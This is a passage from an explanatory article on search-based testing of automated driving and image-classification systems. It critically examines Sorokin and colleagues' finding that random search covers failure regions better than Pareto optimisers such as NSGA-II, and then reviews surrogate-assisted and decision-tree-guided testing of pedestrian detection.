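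The number of filled cells depends on where the boundaries lie. A's five nearly identical tests fall on both sides of the boundary at 0.2, so when there are five cells, A fills as many as B or C. The table omits speed because it depends on the order in which each generator ran its tests, including those that passed.

### Does the size of the test set matter?

Sorokin and colleagues state that the size of the test set does not affect CID, and that CID can therefore compare sets of different sizes. They are right that the formula doesn't average over the generator's tests, so finding more failures can't worsen the score. It can worsen average distance. If C keeps its earlier failures and also finds the one at 0.2, its average distance drops from 0.8 to 0.53, while its CID improves from 0.10 to 0.067.

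A larger set of failing tests still has more chances to lower CID. An added test lowers CID if it is closer to some reference failure than every existing test is, and otherwise leaves CID unchanged. If A finds one more failure, at 0.8, its CID falls from 0.317 to 0.06, slightly better than B's. Another test at 0.205 would change nothing, because every reference failure already has a closer test.

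If failures are scattered at random through an *n*-dimensional region, the typical distance to the nearest one is roughly proportional to *m*<sup>−1/*n*</sup>, where *m* is the number of failures. In three dimensions, doubling the number of failures lowers CID by about 21%, and halving CID requires eight times as many failures. CID values are therefore comparable only between methods given equal budgets, and they partly reflect how many failures each method found.

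This makes NSGA-II's worse coverage in the parking study more convincing, because it found far more failures than random search. But OMOPSO found fewer failures than random search, 57 against 89, in the single runs that Sorokin and colleagues plotted, so some of its worse coverage may come from having fewer points.

### Comparing generators that depend on chance

*A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) explains that a randomised algorithm gives a different result on every run, so a comparison needs many runs and a statistical test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) summarises their advice as four steps: repeat the runs often enough, use a test that does not assume a bell-shaped distribution, report the size of the difference, and correct for multiple comparisons.

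Researchers usually compare two generators with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also known as the Mann–Whitney U test. Suppose generator X finds 12, 15 and 20 failures in three runs, and generator Y finds 8, 10 and 14. When all six results are ranked from lowest to highest, X's have ranks 3, 5 and 6, a sum of 14. If the generators were equally good, all 20 ways of giving X three of the six ranks would be equally likely. Two of these give X a sum of 14 or more, and two others favour Y just as strongly, so the *p*-value is 4/20, or 0.2. This is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

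The Vargha–Delaney effect size, *Â*<sub>12</sub>, is the probability that a random run of one method has a higher value than a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. X has the higher value in eight of the nine possible pairs, so *Â*<sub>12</sub> is 8/9, or 0.89. *Boosting API Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2020) gives a formula that uses the rank sum *R*<sub>1</sub> of the first method, with *m* and *n* as the numbers of runs:

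*Â*<sub>12</sub> = (*R*<sub>1</sub>/*m* − (*m* + 1)/2)/*n* = (14/3 − 2)/3 = 0.89

An effect size of 0.5 means no difference between the two methods, and Sorokin and colleagues call anything above 0.71 or below 0.29 large. For CID, where lower is better, an effect size of 0 means that the first method did better in every comparison.

X's advantage is large but not significant, because three runs each are too few. Even if X had won all nine pairs, the *p*-value would be 0.1. With ten runs each, as in the parking study, winning every pair gives a *p*-value of about 0.00001. With enough runs, almost any difference becomes significant, and only the effect size shows whether it is big enough to matter. For yes-or-no results, such as whether a run found any failure, *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) uses the odds ratio instead. If one method succeeds in eight of ten runs and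 another in four, their odds are 8:2 and 4:6, which gives an odds ratio of 6.

Sorokin and colleagues say they used the rank-sum test, but their *p*-values for the parking system match the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares runs in pairs. When one method wins all ten pairs, the signed-rank *p*-value is 2/1,024, or 0.00195. They report 0.0019 where random search won every comparison. The rank-sum test fits better because the runs are independent, not paired. Under the strict oracle, they report *p* = 0.084 for random search against NSGA-II and treat the result as a tie. Their effect size of 0.23 corresponds to a rank-sum *p*-value of about 0.04, in favour of random search.

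That result would not be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is a 64% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05. Sorokin and colleagues made 18 comparisons with random search, though most of their differences were too large for a correction to matter.

Statistical tests cannot correct for an unfair set-up, so all methods need the same oracle and the same budget, including any time spent on training models. In the parking study, the number of grid points marked as failures is nine times higher under the loose oracle than under the strict one, which would hide most differences between generators. An optimiser may also lose only because it is badly configured. Sorokin and colleagues chose the settings of their optimisers in preliminary experiments, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation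 for random search's better coverage. When a tuned optimiser wins, a tester with a new system should count the effort of tuning as part of the optimiser's budget.

### Do distant inputs reveal different faults?

Measures of spread are useful only if inputs that are far apart tend to fail for different reasons. A *fault* is the defect behind a failure, and one fault can cause many failures. Faults in a neural network can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

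Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore estimated faults by clustering. They collected the images a classifier got wrong and described each by its true and predicted labels and 512 visual features from a separate, pretrained network. They then grouped similar images and counted each group as one fault. They found 85 groups for one digit classifier.

To check the groups, they retrained two classifiers on 85% of the images from one group and tested them on the remaining 15%. The original classifier had got all of these images wrong. After retraining, one classifier got 67% of the held-out images right, but only 28% of the images in other groups. The groups seem to reflect different problems, though not entirely separate ones.

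The study's best measure of variety was *geometric diversity*. Each image becomes a row of features in a matrix *V*, and the diversity of the set is det(*VV*<sup>T</sup>), the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image is instead (0.9, 0.1), close to the first, the diversity drops to 0.01. Two identical images have a diversity of zero.

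The researchers drew 60 random sets of images at each of several sizes and compared the diversity of each set with the number of faults it revealed. In four combinations of dataset and classifier, the rank correlation was between 0.25 and 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The misclassified images in more diverse sets tended to come from more groups, and so revealed more faults, but the link was modest. In preliminary experiments, diversity had no significant correlation with the share of images that the classifier got wrong.

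The same visual features determine both the diversity and the fault groups, so a varied set might reach more groups automatically. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether sets that covered more clusters of images in general also covered more fault groups, and found no significant positive correlation. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, since both measures still use the same features. All the sets were random samples of existing images, so the study did not test the tightly packed failures that an optimiser produces.

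The later study *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) used NSGA-II to choose diverse images that the classifier was uncertain about. This method revealed up to 4 percentage points more faults than the next best one, and far more than random selection. The search maximised diversity in the same visual features that the fault estimate uses, which may have helped it. It also selected from existing images, which is easier than generating new ones.

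Work from 2025 and 2026 often defines the type of fault more simply, as the pair of true and predicted labels. For ten digits there are 90 types, such as a 7 that the classifier labels as a 1. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), two methods that choose inputs unlike the training data found the most varied fault types. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) ranks inputs by signs of instability in the network and reports 17.5% to 37.6% more fault diversity than competing methods, so distance between inputs is not the only guide to different faults. Label pairs are also a coarse measure, since every test in the digit study by Sorokin and colleagues starts from a 5, which leaves at most nine types.

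A large test set is not necessarily diverse. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) clustered CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images of objects such as cats and trucks. By this measure, 40 images, one from each cluster, represented the diversity of the whole set.

There is less evidence for driving systems and trained agents. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) notes that diversity measures designed for images do not carry over directly to the lists of settings that describe an agent's environment. *Dynasto* (2026), a test generator for autonomous driving, clustered the failures it found and got slightly more clusters with a genetic algorithm than with random search, but the difference was not significant. Each cluster groups similar failures, and different clusters may share a cause.

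Sorokin and colleagues did not investigate the causes of the parking system's failures either. Two failing tests can be far apart in the search space and still have the same cause, such as late braking. Better coverage of the failure region gives an engineer more varied evidence for finding causes, but it does not measure how many there are.

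## Valet parking and handwritten digits: random search covers more of the failure region

Sorokin and colleagues released the study behind the parking and digit examples in October 2024 and published it in *Empirical Software Engineering*. Earlier comparisons of guided and random search had counted failures or measured their diversity, not how much of the failure region each method reached. The closest earlier work they cite is by Nabhan and colleagues (2019), who also mapped failures on a grid. Nabhan's team counted how many failing grid points had a discovered failure nearby, but did not study Pareto optimisers.

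Sorokin and colleagues compared four methods: random search, NSGA-II, OMOPSO, and the diversified NSGA-II with its novelty reward and random replacements. Each run had a budget of 2,000 tests on the parking system and 1,000 on the digit classifier, where the optimisers ran 50 rounds of 20 tests. The researchers ran every method ten times, and for the digits they used 20 different images of a 5 as starting points so that the result would not depend on one image. The classifier is a small network that comes with the neural-network library Keras. It was a standard subject for testing research, but not a strong image classifier even in 2024.

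### How often the two systems fail

Each system had three oracles. The parking oracles set thresholds on both fitness values, where lower distance values were more dangerous. The digit oracles used only the confidence difference, which cannot go below −1.

| System and oracle | What counts as a failure | Failing grid points | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, loose | Distance value below −0.7, speed above 1 m/s | 558 of 15,625 | 3.6% |
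| Parking, medium | Distance value below −0.8, speed above 2 m/s | 90 of 15,625 | 0.6% |
| Parking, strict | Distance value below −0.9, speed above 2 m/s | 62 of 15,625 | 0.4% |
| Digits, loose | Confidence difference below −0.5 | 266 of 1,000 | 26.6% |
| Digits, medium | Confidence difference below −0.7 | 242 of 1,000 | 24.2% |
| Digits, strict | Confidence difference below −0.95 | 181 of 1,000 | 18.1% |

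Sorokin and colleagues say the strict parking oracle requires a higher speed than the medium one, but the thresholds they list differ only in distance. They also give two sizes for the digit grid, 1,000 points in the text and 15,625 in a caption. The percentages are only possible with 1,000 points, and 15,625 is the size of the parking grid, so the number in the caption was probably copied by mistake. The digit grid has ten values per variable, so 1,000 points means three input variables, the same number as for parking.

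The two systems pose very different search problems. About one random digit in four fails, so random search needs four or five draws on average to find a failure, and no optimiser can improve on that by much. Sorokin and colleagues checked that the parking problem is hard enough to need an optimiser, but they did not check this for the digits. The three digit oracles also define nearly the same failure region. Of the 266 failures under the loose oracle, 181 also fail the strict one, so the network is almost certain of the wrong label in about two-thirds of its failures. The parking oracles are a better test of whether the size of the failure region matters, because the strict region is one-ninth the size of the loose one.

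### Coverage

Random search had the best average Coverage Inverted Distance (CID, the average distance from a known failure to the nearest one found) under all three parking oracles. Each average covers ten runs and is measured against the 15,625-point grid, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Loose | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.073 (0.004) | 0.171 (0.035) | 0.272 (0.140) |
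| Diversified NSGA-II | 0.153 (0.026) | 0.243 (0.122) | 0.313 (0.136) |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 (0.029) | 0.326 (0.216) | 0.451 (0.260) |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 (0.055) | 0.338 (0.155) | 0.438 (0.225) |

Under the loose oracle, NSGA-II's average score was about three times that of random search (lower is better), and each of the ten random runs beat every run of every optimiser. NSGA-II's scores also varied much more between runs, so a single run may cover the region considerably better or worse than its average suggests. A single run of random search on this problem will score close to its average.

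The advantage is less certain under the stricter oracles. The next table gives the *p*-value and then the effect size for each comparison with random search. Effect sizes below 0.5 favour random search.

| Random search against | Loose | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.0019; 0 | 0.0019; 0.09 | 0.084; 0.23 |
| OMOPSO | 0.0019; 0 | 0.0097; 0.13 | 0.049; 0.23 |
| Diversified NSGA-II | 0.0019; 0 | 0.083; 0.25 | 0.49; 0.39 |

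In their introduction, Sorokin and colleagues say random search beat NSGA-II under only one parking oracle, but according to their test results and conclusion, it did so under two, the loose and the medium. They also write that random search did better under 11 of 12 alternative failure definitions, but there are only six definitions, three per system. The 12 are comparisons, six with NSGA-II and six with OMOPSO, and the exception is the comparison with NSGA-II under the strict parking oracle.

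That exception depends on the choice of statistical test. Under the strict oracle, random search has the same effect size, 0.23, against NSGA-II and OMOPSO, yet one comparison counts as a tie and the other as a win. A rank-sum test would give both a *p*-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Random search probably covers the strict region better than NSGA-II and OMOPSO, but ten runs are too few to be sure. There is no good evidence that it differs from the diversified NSGA-II under that oracle.

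On the digits, random search did better under all three oracles and from early in the run. Its effect size was 0.02 against both NSGA-II and OMOPSO, so it had the lower CID in about 98 of every 100 pairings, and 0.07 to 0.08 against the diversified NSGA-II. The *p*-values are closer to zero than ten paired runs allow (the minimum is about 0.002), so Sorokin and colleagues must have pooled runs from different starting images. Runs from the same image share a failure region and are not fully independent, which makes the *p*-values too small. This hardly affects the comparison, because the effect sizes are so extreme.

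The ranking on the parking system depends on the test budget. Random search had better average coverage than plain NSGA-II from about 300 tests onwards, but it overtook the diversified version only after about 500 tests under the medium oracle and 1,500 under the strict one. After 1,500 tests, the expected number of failures found by random search under the strict oracle is about six. A tester limited to 1,000 simulations would therefore have got slightly better average coverage of the strict region from the diversified NSGA-II.

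Sorokin and colleagues expect longer runs to change little, because the scores had levelled off by the end. This can't be quite right for random search, because new independent draws keep filling the gaps between old ones. If the optimisers have really levelled off, a larger budget would widen random search's lead.

Random search still had the best coverage when the comparison was repeated with other reference sets, but some of these checks are weak. A set built from 1,000 parking tests should contain about 36 failures under the loose oracle, six under the medium one and four under the strict one. With four reference failures, a method's score depends heavily on whether it happened to generate a test near one of them. The sets built from 8,000 tests are more informative, with about 32 failures under the strict oracle. Under the two stricter oracles, whether NSGA-II or OMOPSO ranks higher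 depends on the reference set, so there is little reason to prefer either for covering small regions.

Diversifying NSGA-II narrowed its gap to random search. On the parking system, the gap shrank by 49% under the loose oracle, 57% under the medium one and 75% under the strict one, an average of about 60%. For the digits, Sorokin and colleagues report an average reduction of about 44%. The improvement over plain NSGA-II was statistically significant under the loose parking oracle and all three digit oracles, but the diversified version never had a better final average than random search.

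How much these differences matter to an engineer depends on the units. CID adds up differences in car speed, pedestrian speed and starting time, and Sorokin and colleagues do not describe rescaling them. If they used the raw values, starting time counts most. NSGA-II's 0.231 could then mean that a typical failure lies less than a quarter of a second from one it found. If they rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1, the same score could mean an error of more than a second. Because the score is an average, it can also be low when most failures are very close to a discovered one but a separate pocket is far from all of them.

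### Number of failures

NSGA-II found far more failures than random search. Sorokin and colleagues plotted one run of each method under the loose and strict parking oracles. The first row gives the expected number of failures, *np*.

| | Loose oracle | Multiple of expected | Strict oracle | Multiple of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for random search | 72 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Random search | 89 | 1.2 | 10 | 1.3 |
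| NSGA-II | 429 | 6.0 | 111 | 14 |
| Diversified NSGA-II | 137 | 1.9 | 69 | 8.6 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.6 |

Random search found 89 failures, about two standard deviations above the expected 72. Only two or three random runs in a hundred would find that many, so either the plotted run was lucky or the failure rate estimated from the grid is slightly too low.

Luck of this kind could not explain NSGA-II's results. More than a fifth of its tests failed under the loose oracle, compared with an expected 3.6% of random tests. Random search would need almost 12,000 tests to collect 429 failures, which would take 33 or 66 hours, depending on which of the two reported running times for the grid is right. Both running times come to almost exactly a round number of seconds per test, so at least one may have been calculated from a rounded time rather than measured.

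Guidance helped more when failures were rarer, with NSGA-II's advantage growing from 6 to 14 times the expected number. This is what one hopes for from an optimiser, since random sampling wastes more tests as the failure region shrinks, while a search can stay in the region once it has found it. These figures come from single runs, though, and Sorokin and colleagues don't report the average number of failures over all ten runs.

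OMOPSO found fewer failures than expected from random search, although both shortfalls are small enough to be due to chance. Its particles may have kept moving through the failure region without settling there. In the plots, its failures are more spread out than NSGA-II's but leave larger gaps than random search does. The diversified NSGA-II found a third as many failures as plain NSGA-II under the loose oracle, but its CID improved from 0.231 to 0.153.

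An engineer who needs hundreds of failing examples, for instance to train a model that predicts failures, might reasonably choose NSGA-II. But nearly all of those examples would come from the same part of the failure region, so the model would learn little about the rest.

### Time to the first failure

Sorokin and colleagues also report that NSGA-II found its first failure on the parking system sooner, measured by the average "iteration" of the first failure over ten runs. They don't define an iteration, and how much the comparison means depends on that definition.

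For the optimisers, an iteration must be a full round of 40 tests. NSGA-II averaged 1.5 iterations under the loose oracle, and no method that starts without information could average 1.5 single tests when only 3.6% of inputs fail. If random search also counts in batches of 40, its expected average can be calculated from its failure rate, *p*. A batch contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>, and the expected number of batches is 1 divided by that probability.

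| | Loose | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II, reported | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Diversified NSGA-II, reported | 1.1 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| OMOPSO, reported | 1.8 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Random search, reported | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Random search, expected in batches of 40 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Random search, expected in single tests | 28 | 174 | 250 |

The reported figures for random search don't make sense either as single tests or as batches of 40. If they were single tests, random search would have found failures far sooner than its failure rate allows. If they were batches, the 7 and the 10 would be somewhat slow but possible, but the 5 under the loose oracle would be implausible. Random search would have needed well over a hundred tests, on average over ten runs, to hit a region that takes up 3.6% of the space, yet the plotted run hit that region 89 times in 2,000 draws.

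No other batch size fits all three figures, because the loose figure implies about 6 tests per iteration and the other two imply about 27. The figures for random search are also all whole numbers, unlike those for the optimisers. Three averages of ten runs would rarely all be whole numbers, so Sorokin and colleagues may have rounded these figures or calculated them differently.

Most of the speed advantage disappears if the optimisers are compared with the expected values instead. Under the loose oracle, random search should need 1.3 batches, slightly better than NSGA-II's 1.5. This makes sense because the first population usually contains a failure. Under the medium oracle, NSGA-II's 4.5 is about the same as the expected 4.8. OMOPSO is slower than the expected value under every oracle.

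Only NSGA-II under the strict oracle has a clear lead over random search, finding its first failure in an average of 3.4 rounds against an expected 6.8. Its first failure came between the 97th and 136th test on average, compared with the 250th for random search, so it saves about 20 to 50 minutes of simulation. Ten random searches would average 3.4 rounds or fewer only about 2% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although this is the most favourable of nine comparisons.

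The size of that lead is doubtful for another reason. Every failure under the strict oracle is also a failure under the medium one, so within a single run the first medium failure cannot come after the first strict one. Yet NSGA-II's first failure comes, on average, at round 4.5 under the medium oracle and round 3.4 under the strict one. The two averages must therefore come from different runs, and because NSGA-II never uses the oracle to choose its tests, the difference between them is pure noise. Averages that can be off by a round or more don't support a precise claim about speed, and Sorokin and colleagues report no statistical test for them.

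The study is therefore evidence that NSGA-II finds more failures than random search, but weaker evidence that it finds the first one sooner. With a population of 40 and a failure region that takes up a few per cent of the space, the search can often find the first failure by chance. Guidance helps mainly afterwards, when the search can generate new tests from a failing one.

### The argument from dimensions

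Sorokin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that Pareto optimisers cannot cover a failure region well, whatever their settings. The argument compares dimensions (a curve has one, a surface has two and a solid has three).

With two fitness functions, every test is a point on a plane. The oracle marks a region of this plane as failures, such as all points where both values are below a threshold. The Pareto front cannot fill this region because it is at most a curve along the edge of the points that tests can reach. Among tests with the same first value, only those with the lowest second value can belong to the front. With *m* fitness functions, the front has at most *m* − 1 dimensions, whereas the failure region has *m*.

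They then apply the same reasoning to the inputs. If there are *n* input variables and none is redundant, the failure region has *n* dimensions. They claim that the Pareto set has at most *n* − 1 dimensions, so even a perfect optimiser would return only a thin slice of the region.

A simple case shows how much this can reduce coverage. Suppose the failure region is a square of side 1 and the Pareto set is its diagonal. The average distance from a point in the square to the diagonal is about 0.24, so an optimiser's CID would never fall below that, even with ten thousand tests on the diagonal. Around half a dozen failures scattered at random over the square would give about the same CID.

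The claim about inputs is not true in general. Suppose a test input is a point in a plane, and the three fitness functions to minimise are its distances to the corners of a triangle. Then every point of the triangle is Pareto-optimal, including its whole interior. To see why, take a point *x* in the triangle and write it as a weighted average of the corners *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>3</sub>, with weights *λ*<sub>1</sub>, *λ*<sub>2</sub> and *λ*<sub>3</sub> that are not negative and add up to 1. For any other point *y*, expanding the squares gives:

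Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> · (|*y* − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>|² − |*x* − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>|²) = |*y* − *x*|²

The right-hand side is positive, so at least one of the bracketed differences is positive. Moving from *x* to *y* therefore increases the distance to at least one corner, so *y* does not dominate *x*. The Pareto set has two dimensions, the same as the search space. If the triangle has sides of length 1 and the oracle counts a failure whenever all three distances are below 0.7, the entire failure region lies inside the triangle, so a search that covered the Pareto set would cover every failure.

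Sorokin and colleagues write that their argument does not depend on the number of fitness functions. Whether the triangle contradicts them depends on which version of their assumptions one uses. Their introduction requires only that the oracle define a region with as many dimensions as there are fitness functions, and the triangle meets that condition. Their formal definition requires the fitness values of actual failing inputs to fill such a region. Smooth functions of two input variables cannot fill a three-dimensional region, so the formal definition implicitly rules out having more smooth fitness functions than input variables.

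Plateaus are another exception. If many inputs all reach the best possible value on every fitness function, none of them dominates another, and the Pareto set can have as many dimensions as the failure region. A plateau in only one function has a milder effect. If the parking study gave every collision the same distance value, the best tests would be collisions at the car's top speed. The pedestrian's speed and starting time could still vary, so the Pareto set would be a surface in the three-dimensional search space.

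For smooth functions without such coincidences, the Pareto set usually has at most *m* − 1 dimensions. The parking system and the digit classifier each have two fitness functions and three inputs, so their Pareto sets should be curves, or surfaces at most, inside three-dimensional failure regions. The argument therefore holds for both systems in the study, though not for every system. The novelty reward in the diversified NSGA-II adds a third fitness function, which raises the limit from a curve to a surface. The reward also changes as the archive grows, so that version has no fixed Pareto set to which the argument could apply.

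Dimensions alone also cannot determine how good the coverage is, because any list of tests is a finite set of points and so has zero dimensions, whether an optimiser or random search produced it. The coverage depends on how far the failure region extends from the Pareto set. If the square in the example were a strip only 0.1 wide with the Pareto set along its middle, the average distance would drop from 0.24 to 0.025, and random search would need dozens of failures to match it.

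A stricter oracle can test this argument because it keeps only the failures with the best fitness values. These should lie closer to the Pareto set, so NSGA-II should catch up with random search. The ratio of its average CID to that of random search did fall, from 3.2 under the loose oracle to 2.0 under the medium one and 1.6 under the strict one. Sorokin and colleagues also report that the absolute difference shrank, but in their final averages it grew slightly, from 0.158 under the loose oracle to 0.167 under the medium one and 0.166 under the strict one. Random search's scores got worse because it had fewer failures to cover the region with, and this would have lowered the ratio even if closeness to the Pareto set had no effect.

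### What clustering explains

A bigger problem is that the argument concerns the Pareto set, where the search is supposed to end up, but Sorokin and colleagues calculated CID from all the failures that a method found at any point in the run. NSGA-II ends with a population of 40, so at least 389 of its 429 failures under the loose oracle were not in its final population. If those failures had been spread over the failure region, NSGA-II could have had excellent coverage however thin its final front was.

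The tests were clustered because NSGA-II places new tests closer to their parents as the population contracts. Once the population is inside part of the failure region, most of its tests fail and most are near-copies. This explains both the many failures and the poor coverage, whereas the dimension argument explains only the poor coverage.

Clustering also explains why NSGA-II's scores varied so much. Each run settles in a part of the failure region that depends on its early tests, and some parts are more central than others. Under the loose oracle, OMOPSO's average CID was less than half of NSGA-II's, although it found far fewer failures. Clustering explains this too, since OMOPSO's failures were further apart in the plots. A limit on the Pareto set's dimensions would not explain the difference, because both methods pursue the same set.

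Two features of the digit experiment make clustering worse. The optimisers start from slight deformations of one image and have to spread out from there. They also minimise the brightness of the strokes, which none of the digit oracles use. The faintest digit found so far is always on the Pareto front, so NSGA-II keeps it even if the network classifies it correctly. NSGA-II therefore uses some of its budget to make digits fainter, whether or not that leads to failures. Random search ignores fitness, so it doesn't have this problem, and the size of its lead on the digits may partly reflect a poor choice of fitness function.

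The study cannot fully separate clustering from the limits of Pareto optimisation, because Sorokin and colleagues left out optimisers that do not use Pareto dominance. An evolutionary search with a single fitness function would also generate new tests near its best ones, and if it covered the region as poorly as NSGA-II, Pareto dominance would not be the cause. Scoring the final populations separately would also help, since the dimension argument applies directly to them. The improvement from diversification fits both explanations, because the novelty reward pushes tests apart and also adds a fitness function.

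Pareto search can still do well when the target is the Pareto set. *TESTNAV* (2026) combines several distortions of a model's input at different strengths and searches for the Pareto set, the combinations with the best trade-offs between damaging the model's performance and keeping the input close to the original. Only tests in this set count as successes. In a setting with a broad Pareto front, the Pareto-guided search scored 0.704 for how quickly it recovered these combinations, against 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search that always moved to the best neighbour. In the parking study, by contrast, most failures lay away from the front, so the optimiser was not directed towards them.

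Both systems that Sorokin and colleagues tested have only three input variables and failure rates of at least 0.4%, so random search would be likely to find several failures in every run. If failures were far rarer, most random runs would find none, and their coverage would be negligible. The parking system belongs to an industrial partner, so outside researchers cannot rerun the parking tests, though they can check the published results and repeat the digit experiment. For future work, Sorokin and colleagues propose combining random testing with learned models, which would keep the spread of random draws while testing fewer inputs that are unlikely to cause failures.

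## Pedestrian detection: search guided by learned models

Guided search can help most when simulations are slow and the search space is large, because random search can then sample only a small part of the space. Tests of driver-assistance systems with pedestrians often meet both conditions, and researchers have tried to get more from each simulation by training models on earlier results. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) describes two uses for such a model. It can predict a test's result without running the simulation, or it can direct the tests towards the most critical parts of the search space.

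### Skipping simulations that are unlikely to matter

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, used a model in the first way. They tested PeVi, an industrial camera system that warns drivers of pedestrians ahead when visibility is poor. Five numbers described a test: the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. The search minimised three fitness values:

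- the smallest distance between car and pedestrian;
- the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the zone ahead of the car in which PeVi should give a red alert;
- the shortest time to collision, assuming that both keep their course and speed.

A simulation took two minutes on average, so the budget of 150 minutes allowed about 75 tests, compared with 2,000 in the parking study.

The researchers trained one neural network per fitness function on 1,000 simulated tests. On tests held back from training, the networks explained between 84% and 99% of the variation in the fitness values. The researchers used the networks' errors to set a margin around each prediction that should contain the true value 95% of the time. This gives every unsimulated test an optimistic value for the search (the prediction minus the margin, since low values are dangerous) and a pessimistic value (the prediction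 plus the margin).

Plain NSGA-II would simulate all ten new tests in a generation and then choose ten survivors from the new tests and the ten before them. The version with surrogates, NSGA-II-SM, tries to choose the same survivors with fewer simulations:

1. The networks predict the fitness values of the ten new tests.
2. The algorithm ranks all 20 tests, using optimistic values for those it has not simulated.
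3. If the top test already has a simulated result, it survives, because no unsimulated test is likely to beat it.
4. If the top test has only a prediction, the algorithm simulates the unsimulated test with the best pessimistic values and ranks the tests again.
5. Once ten tests have survived, the algorithm discards the rest, including any that it never simulated.

Suppose there is one fitness function, the margin is 1 and two tests can survive. Two old tests have simulated values of 2 and 3, and two new ones have predicted values of 2.5 and 5. The optimistic values of the new tests are 1.5 and 4, so the first ranks top and the algorithm simulates it. If its true value is 2.8, the tests with 2 and 2.8 survive. The algorithm drops the other new test without running it, because even its optimistic value of 4 is worse than both.

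NSGA-II-SM needed 7.9 simulations per generation on average instead of ten, so it could complete nine or ten generations in 150 minutes instead of seven or eight.

The shortcut is safe as long as no true value is lower than its optimistic value. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues put the chance of matching plain NSGA-II in a given generation at 97.5%, but that is the probability that a single prediction stays within its bound. Ten new tests with three fitness values each need 30 predictions, and if the errors were independent, all 30 would stay within their bounds only 47% of the time. The real chance of a match is probably higher, because many of these errors would not change which tests survive, but the study has no sound basis for 97.5%.

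Over 40 runs, NSGA-II-SM clearly beat random search from 30 minutes onwards. The main measure was *hypervolume*, the size of the region of fitness values that the tests on the front dominate, up to a fixed reference point. For the earlier front of (1,4), (2,2) and (4,1), with a reference point of (5,5), the hypervolume is 11. Adding the failing test D at (3,3) doesn't change the hypervolume because B dominates it. Hypervolume therefore measures what NSGA-II is designed to improve, and doesn't count failures that random search finds away from the front.

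The surrogates made less difference. NSGA-II-SM had a better average than plain NSGA-II and a much better worst run, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers compared only NSGA-II-SM with random search, so the study has no statistical test of plain NSGA-II against random search.

Training the surrogate networks also took 1,000 simulations, or about 33 hours at two minutes each. That is about 13 times the 150-minute budget, so the budget cannot have included it. A tester who has run those simulations already has the results of 1,000 tests, which the researchers chose to be as different from one another as possible. The surrogates save time overall only if the tester can reuse them for many searches, and a change to the system may make them out of date.

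Another problem with treating the result as evidence about failures is that the three fitness values do not depend on whether PeVi detects the pedestrian. PeVi only warns the driver, and the car and the pedestrian move at constant speeds, so the values would be the same with the camera switched off. The search looks for dangerous encounters, and PeVi may fail in some of them. The researchers showed the company's engineers scenarios they had not known about, in which PeVi missed a pedestrian or detected one very late, but did not report how many such failures each method found.

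### Narrowing the search with a decision tree

The same group's next study, *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018), used a model in the second way, to choose where to search. The group tested an automated emergency braking system. They kept the five earlier inputs and added precipitation, fog, road shape and visibility, which have 11,242 possible combinations. A test was critical if the system detected a pedestrian in front of the car with more than 50% certainty, but the car still hit the pedestrian at over 30 kilometres per hour. The three fitness functions measured how close the pedestrian came to the camera's field of view, how certain the detection was and the car's speed on impact.

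A *decision tree* divides tests into groups one condition at a time, using the condition that best separates critical tests from the others at each step. In one example, 21% of 1,200 tests were critical. The tree first separated curved roads with a radius of 10 to 40 metres, where 41% of tests were critical, from all other roads, where 2% were. Two more conditions, on the pedestrian's speed and direction, led to a group of 230 tests, 69% of them critical. This group corresponds to a quarter of the search space.

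The algorithm, NSGA-II-DT, treats every final group in which most tests are critical as a critical region. It runs five generations of NSGA-II inside each region, adds the new results to the old ones and builds a new tree. It does not search further in regions where at least 95% of the tests are critical, because there is little left to learn about their boundaries. Over five to seven trees, the average size of a critical region fell from 17.2% of the search space to 3.5%.

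This narrowing saves simulations, but it can miss failures. About 13 critical tests (2%) are on other roads, and the search generates no more tests near them unless a later tree has different boundaries.

With 15 runs of 24 hours each, NSGA-II-DT found 731 distinct critical tests, 78% more than the 411 found by plain NSGA-II. NSGA-II-DT also produced more distinct tests overall (1,045 against 708), and a larger share of them were critical (70% against 58%). The number of simulations behind these results is unclear, because plain NSGA-II averaged 22 generations with a population of 100, which would take 44 hours at the reported 1.2 minutes per simulation, well over the 24-hour limit. The study shows that the decision tree improved on NSGA-II, but it did not include random search as a baseline, so it does not show whether either method beats random testing.

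The trees were also useful beyond guiding the search. Three engineers at the company found the critical regions easy to understand and suggested a camera with a wider field of view, or a second camera, for curved roads. Early results had not shown curved roads as critical, which led the researchers to find an error in the sensor output that had made some collisions count as harmless. An engineer could get some of this benefit from random search by fitting a tree to its results afterwards. Random tests would include fewer failures, but they would sample the whole search space.

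### Curved boundaries

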